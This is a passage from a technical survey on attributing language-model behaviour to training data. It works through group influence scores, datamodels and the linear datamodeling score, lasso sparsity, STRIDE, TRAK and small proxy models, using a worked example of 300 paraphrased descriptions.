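A group's total score means little without a comparison to random groups of the same size, which show how large a total to expect when the documents have nothing particular in common. Totals tend to grow with the number of documents, and almost any English text may make an English answer slightly more likely. Errors in the query's gradient can also raise or lower the scores of many documents at once.

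Suppose 300 paraphrases have a total score of 12, and random groups of 300 documents have an average total of 6 with a standard deviation of 2. The paraphrases are then three standard deviations above average, which would be convincing for a single group proposed in advance. But if the researcher has tried 1,000 groups, the highest of 1,000 random groups would typically also be more than three standard deviations above average. The researcher should therefore compare the highest-scoring candidate group with the highest-scoring of an equal number of random groups.

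A random comparison group should match the chosen group in more than size, because longer documents, code and text in the language of the query may all have unusual scores regardless of topic. Dai and colleagues matched their random sentences for length and word frequency. If the researcher used influence scores to choose the group's members, the total will be high even if the scores are noise, so a random group is no longer a fair comparison. One solution is to choose the group with scores from one trained model and calculate its total with scores from another.

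Even with well-matched controls, the comparison is biased against redundant groups, because summed scores may be roughly right for random documents but far too small for 300 paraphrases. A high total compared with the controls is therefore good evidence that a group matters, but a group with an ordinary total may matter too. Correcting each total for the group's own curvature before comparing them should reduce this bias.

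### Tests on language-model pretraining

The most relevant test on pretraining data is Sindlinger and colleagues' work on grammar, which used simple averages. Dai and colleagues also removed large sets of sentences, but chose them by individual score. Both teams used very small language models.

The evidence for the corrections comes from settings other than large language model pretraining. Koh and colleagues tested the Newton estimate on logistic regression, and Rubinstein and Hopkins tested rescaled scores on it too. Basu and colleagues got their gains on linear models, and neither Choi and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested anything larger than small neural networks. Heo and colleagues used a large language model, but only for finetuning. They cite two 2025 papers on choosing pretraining data, one using groups and the other diversity, but choosing data to improve a model is a different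 problem from finding the group behind an existing behavior.

Computing the gradients may be feasible. Heo and colleagues needed 22 GPU-hours to extract compressed gradients for their pool of 270,000 examples with an 8-billion-parameter model. At the same rate, 5 million documents would take about 400 GPU-hours, or more if pretraining documents are longer than those examples. Checking a group's score takes far more compute, because it requires at least one new pretraining run without the group, and a comparison with random removal requires another.

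## Training on many subsets: datamodels and related methods

If a developer has to retrain anyway, each new run can leave out many documents at once and provide evidence about all of them. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to individual training examples. The method needs no gradients or Hessian and doesn't assume that training reaches a minimum, but it requires training an enormous number of models.

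### Fitting a datamodel

A datamodel predicts a model's result on one query from a list of which examples were in its training set. Fitting one takes five steps:

1. Draw a random subset that contains a fixed share of the data, such as half.
2. Train a new model on that subset alone.
3. Record its result on the query.
4. Repeat this many thousands of times.
5. Fit a linear regression that predicts the result from which examples were present.

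The regression gives each example i a score wᵢ, and the predicted result for a subset is a constant plus the scores of the examples in it. An example's score is roughly the average result of the models that trained on it minus the average result of those that didn't. Every run helps estimate every score, and the same models work for any number of queries.

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small labeled training photographs, and another 2.85 million on subsets of other sizes. Including those trained on a second dataset of satellite images, the total came to about four million classifiers. This was feasible because training a classifier on half of CIFAR-10 took only 17 seconds. They recorded the margin, which is how far a classifier's score for the correct label exceeds its highest score for a wrong one.

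On new random subsets, the predicted and actual margins had a correlation above 0.99. Part of this correlation comes from pooling many images, since datamodels can achieve a high correlation just by reflecting that some images are easier than others. But Ilyas and colleagues also found a strong linear relation for individual images.

They then removed related groups of 10 to 1,280 images, chosen by datamodel scores, influence scores or visual similarity to the query. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for the satellite images. Additive scores can therefore work well even for related groups, although the wide range of group sizes made a high correlation easier to get.

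Datamodels were also much better than other methods at finding small groups of training images that could change a test image's classification. For a fifth of the CIFAR-10 test images studied, removing fewer than 40 training images chosen using datamodels was enough to make networks misclassify the test image on average. The best of the other methods would have needed to remove more than 600. For about half of the test images, even datamodels had to remove more than 250, so the classification of those images seems to depend on a broader set of training images.

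### How subset size changes the scores

Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a plane against a blue sky. Large random subsets nearly always contain plenty of similar photographs, so the result hardly varies, and each similar photograph gets a score near zero even if their total effect is large. Smaller subsets sometimes lack most of these photographs, so the regression can detect their joint effect and divide it among them.

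Smaller subsets are worse for an unusual photograph that the model classifies correctly only because of a few training images. These subsets usually leave out those images along with many others, which makes it hard to isolate the ones that matter.

The 300 paraphrases show how much subset size can matter. If a random subset keeps each document with probability p, the expected score of one paraphrase on the saturation curve is

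c · (1 − c · p)²⁹⁹, where c = 1 − exp(−1/50) ≈ 0.0198

Here c is the effect of the first paraphrase a model sees, and the other factor is the average reduction due to the other paraphrases in the subset. The table also gives the sums for the S-shaped curve, where the behavior appears only after about 150 paraphrases.

| Share of the data kept | Score of one paraphrase (saturation curve) | Sum of 300 scores (saturation curve) | Sum of 300 scores (S-shaped curve) |
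|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.011 | 3.3 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.0060 | 1.8 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.0010 | 0.30 | 3.6 |
| 75% | 0.0002 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| All but one document | 0.00005 | 0.015 | 0.008 |

Removing all 300 paraphrases lowers the behavior by 0.998 on the saturation curve and by 0.999 on the S-shaped one. On the saturation curve, the paraphrases' estimated effects from training on random halves add up to less than a third of the true drop, though that is twenty times the total from leave-one-out retraining. Training on random tenths gives a total more than three times too large. The total is right when subsets keep about 30% of the data, but choosing that fraction would require already knowing the curve. On the S-shaped curve, subsets of a tenth contain about 30 paraphrases, too few for the behavior to appear, so the regression estimates almost no effect.

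Subset size also affects how many models the regression needs. Suppose everything other than the paraphrases makes the result vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. On the saturation curve, one paraphrase's score then reaches two standard errors with about 2,000 models if each is trained on a tenth of the data, and with about 40,000 if each is trained on half. But a model trained on a tenth of the data may be much less capable than the one under study, and might not be able to act on the descriptions at all.

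The image experiments partly fit this pattern. For one test photograph, the datamodel based on subsets of a tenth of the training set identified a set of near-duplicates that the one based on halves missed, but for other photographs the larger subsets did better. In a simulation with linear regression, smaller subsets also worked better for large groups and larger subsets for small ones.

### What the linear datamodeling score can miss

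In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) turned the datamodel procedure into the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the test used for SOURCE and MAGIC. They trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the data, averaged each set of five results, and checked how well an attribution method's summed scores predicted the order of these averages.

The LDS is less subjective than judging whether the top-ranked examples look relevant, and it takes far fewer training runs than measuring every leave-one-out effect. But it adds up individual scores because, as Park and colleagues observe, nearly all attribution methods are additive. It also compares only the order of the results.

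If a query depends only on the 300 paraphrases, the datamodel based on halves would get a perfect LDS of 1, because a subset with more paraphrases always has both a higher sum and a stronger behavior. Even the ordinary correlation would be 0.99. But the datamodel predicts that removing all the paraphrases will lower the behavior by 0.30, when the true figure is 0.998. The prediction is wrong because random halves nearly always contain between 130 and 170 of the paraphrases, and the curve is almost straight over that range.

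### Averaging over every subset size

The Shapley value doesn't require choosing a subset size. It averages over every order of adding the documents, so each document is equally likely to be in any position, and subsets of every size get equal weight. This makes the total for the paraphrases exactly right on both the S-shaped curve and the saturation curve.

On the saturation curve, about 45% of the paraphrases' credit comes from subsets with less than a tenth of the data. Models trained on such small subsets are the least like the one a researcher wants to explain. The ranking problem also remains, because each paraphrase's share is only about 0.0033, which puts it below an unrelated document with an effect of 0.01. If the subsets each contained a tenth of the data, each paraphrase would score 0.011 and narrowly outrank that document, but only because the scores are then too large.

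### How a sparsity penalty erases small effects

With 50,000 scores to estimate from noisy results, an ordinary regression overfits. Ilyas and colleagues therefore minimized

average squared error + λ · Σ |wᵢ|

where the second term penalizes large scores and pushes many of them to exactly zero. This type of regression is called the lasso. The penalty made a large difference. Without it, datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks predicted new results less accurately than datamodels fitted to 10,000 networks with a well-chosen λ.

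When the subsets are random halves of the training data, the lasso moves each score toward zero by about 2λ, and any score smaller than that becomes zero. If 2λ is 0.002, a document's score of 0.05 shrinks to 0.048. But each paraphrase's score of 0.001 becomes zero, so the group's total falls from 0.30 to zero.

The penalty treats one document with a score of 0.3 the same as 300 documents with scores of 0.001, since the absolute values add up to 0.3 in both cases. But the single document explains 300 times as much of the variation between runs, because the 300 small effects mostly average out in random subsets. A regression with this penalty will therefore keep the single document's score before it keeps the 300 small ones.

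For each query, Ilyas and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best predictions on held-out subsets. This partly protects small effects, since with enough models a smaller penalty will predict better. However, the held-out subsets were also random, so a datamodel that leaves out a thinly spread group predicts almost as accurately.

This weakens the evidence that influence is naturally sparse. Park and colleagues set small scores to zero in their method, citing Ilyas and colleagues' finding that each query usually depends on only a few examples. But that finding came from a regression that favors sparse scores. If a sparse datamodel is accurate, a few examples explain most of the variation between random subsets. That would also be true if a large redundant group were present in every subset.

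Ilyas and colleagues suggest that future work could build known structure into the penalty. For example, the penalty could keep or drop all of a group's scores together, so that 300 weak effects would count as joint evidence. Someone would have to define the group first.

### STRIDE

STRIDE, by Dagli and colleagues, depends even more on sparsity because it uses far fewer subsets than documents. It avoids retraining by fitting, for each subset, a small add-on to the finished model that imitates the effect of training on that subset. It then measures how much each add-on changes the loss on the query and uses the lasso to divide those changes among individual documents.

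The add-ons should improve predictions on the documents in their subset, leave predictions on other text nearly unchanged, and produce effects that a sum of individual document scores can explain. Because of the last goal, STRIDE cannot show whether the real effects are additive. Dropping that goal lowered the LDS from 0.158 to 0.096 for the smallest pretrained model and from 0.167 to 0.092 for the largest.

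STRIDE had the highest LDS of the methods compared on pretraining data, but it scored only 0.16 to 0.18. Its predictions therefore matched the order of the subset results only loosely, which is another reason to doubt that a typical query depends on just 55 documents.

On finetuning data, the same method gave nonzero scores to about a third of all documents, or between roughly 17,000 and 81,000 for a typical query. On a dataset of safety conversations, the top 10% of documents held 18% of the total influence. Dagli and colleagues used at most about a thousand subsets, which is too few to determine tens of thousands of separate effects. These flat scores, which suggest thinly spread influence, are therefore no better as evidence than the sparse ones.

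Their closest test of repeated information used leaked exam questions. They put 100 copies of each of several dozen math problems into a finetuning set of about 22,600 examples. The finetuned models solved 82–90% of the leaked problems, compared with about 10–12% of the others. The team then checked whether the leaked text was among the examples with the 100 highest or 100 lowest scores for each problem. STRIDE found it for 33% of the problems, compared with 62% for the gradient-based method LoGRA. STRIDE's lowest scores are all zero, so a leaked copy with no estimated influence could count as found.

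Exact copies are easy to find with a text search, and finding one copy doesn't measure the effect of all 100. Dagli and colleagues did not test groups of differently worded documents or compare a group's total score with the effect of removing the group.

### Including or leaving out whole groups

The subset approach works much better for thinly spread influence when each random subset includes or leaves out whole groups of documents. The regression then has one score per group. Without a penalty, it requires more trained models than scores, so scoring 5 million documents separately takes over 5 million models, while scoring 100 groups takes just over 100.

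Suppose a developer trains 200 models, each on a random half of the 100 groups. If the result varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, each group's score has a standard error of about 0.01. If all 300 paraphrases are in the same group, that group's score is 0.998, far larger than its standard error. Removing one group at a time would be much less efficient, because the same 200 runs would allow only two per group, with a standard error of at least 0.035.

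The 200 runs would still take as much compute as about 100 full pretraining runs, so this is realistic only for small models or for finetuning. A developer with one suspected group would do better to remove only that group. The subset design makes sense when there are many candidate groups.

It also depends on choosing the groups well. If the paraphrases are spread evenly over ten groups, each group scores only 0.045 on the saturation curve, and together they account for 0.45 of the 0.998.

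Scores can be hard to interpret even with only two groups of documents. Suppose either group is enough to produce a behavior, so removing just one has no effect. With random halves, each group scores 0.5, because its presence matters only when the other is absent. Now suppose the behavior needs both groups, so removing either one eliminates it. For example, one group might state that Pangolin answers in German and the other that Latent AI makes Pangolin. Each group again scores 0.5, because its presence now matters only when the other is present.

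Adding a term for the presence of both groups distinguishes the case where either group is enough to produce the behavior from the case where both are needed. The term's coefficient is −1 in the first case and +1 in the second. It resembles the interaction term that Heo and colleagues calculate from gradients, but here it comes from actual training results. With 100 groups there are 4,950 pairs, so a developer would probably test only pairs of groups that already have substantial scores.

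In November 2026, Matlin and colleagues proposed another way to form groups, using attribution during pretraining. A developer would read highly scored documents, suggest a property they share, change how much of the training data has it, and measure the result in a small trial before applying the change to a larger run. Because the property defines a group, the trial would measure the group's effect directly, even if every document in the group had a low score. Matlin and colleagues warn that broad groups can conceal opposing effects. They report no new experiments, so it is unknown whether this method would find a group like the paraphrases.

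### Cheaper scores from fewer runs

TRAK was an early attempt to get the accuracy of datamodels from a handful of trained models. It treats the network as a linear function of its parameters, compresses every gradient by random projection, and calculates scores much like those of an influence function. It then averages the scores over several models, each trained on a different random subset. In 2023, Park and colleagues reported an LDS comparable to that of datamodels with less than a hundredth of the compute.

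TRAK uses models trained on subsets, partly to handle duplicated and redundant data better. The saturation curve shows why this could help. Half the data contains about 150 of the 300 paraphrases, and the slope of the curve at that point gives a total of 0.30 for all 300. That matches the datamodel based on halves and is twenty times the total from a model trained on all the data. But TRAK's last step sets small scores to zero, which could remove the paraphrases again.

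In-Run Data Shapley (2024) estimates Shapley values within a single training run. At each training step, it divides the change in the query among the documents in that batch, then adds up each document's credit across steps. In its simplest form, it gives the same result as TracIn applied at every step, so the first paraphrases in the training order would get most of the credit, even though their true Shapley values would be equal.

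### Whether a small model can stand in for a large one

Subset experiments take less compute with small proxy models. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry found that data affects small and large models similarly, which supports using proxies, but the rankings for Ruis and colleagues' two models were nearly uncorrelated, which casts some doubt on it.

A 2025 study by Coalson and colleagues, which Matlin and colleagues describe, gives an example of a proxy that worked. Coalson and colleagues traced toxic outputs in a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by only 33% and noticeably damaged the model's general language ability.

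They then selected individual tokens in toxic passages, about 2% of the total, and suppressed what the model learned from them during pretraining. This cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. The tokens chosen with the small model also worked for models with up to a billion parameters. The influence came from short passages scattered across many documents, and scoring whole documents had hidden it.

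Toxicity is easy to study with a small proxy model because small models show it too, but out-of-context reasoning may be harder. A small model might learn the Pangolin descriptions and still never answer in German, so removing those descriptions from the training data would appear to have no effect on its replies.

Measuring probabilities instead of replies would help. In Meinke and Evans's experiment with GPT-3 models of 0.4 to 175 billion parameters, the descriptions shifted the log-odds in every size of model, and the smallest shift was about a third of the largest. Detecting an effect a third as large takes about nine times as many runs, but the smallest model needs roughly a four-hundredth of the compute per token, so a proxy could still save a lot of compute for this kind of effect. For behaviors that require combining two facts, the small model may show no shift, and in that case extra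 runs would not help.

A proxy can also give a wrong estimate of how redundant the documents are. Berglund and colleagues found that larger models needed less data to learn and act on a description. Suppose a larger model needs half as many paraphrases as the proxy, so that its curve is 1 − exp(−k/25). Removing all 300 still eliminates the behavior in both models. But with random halves of the data, the individual scores sum to 0.30 in the proxy and 0.03 in the larger model. The proxy would correctly show that the group is important, but its scores would overstate each paraphrase's influence in the larger model about tenfold.
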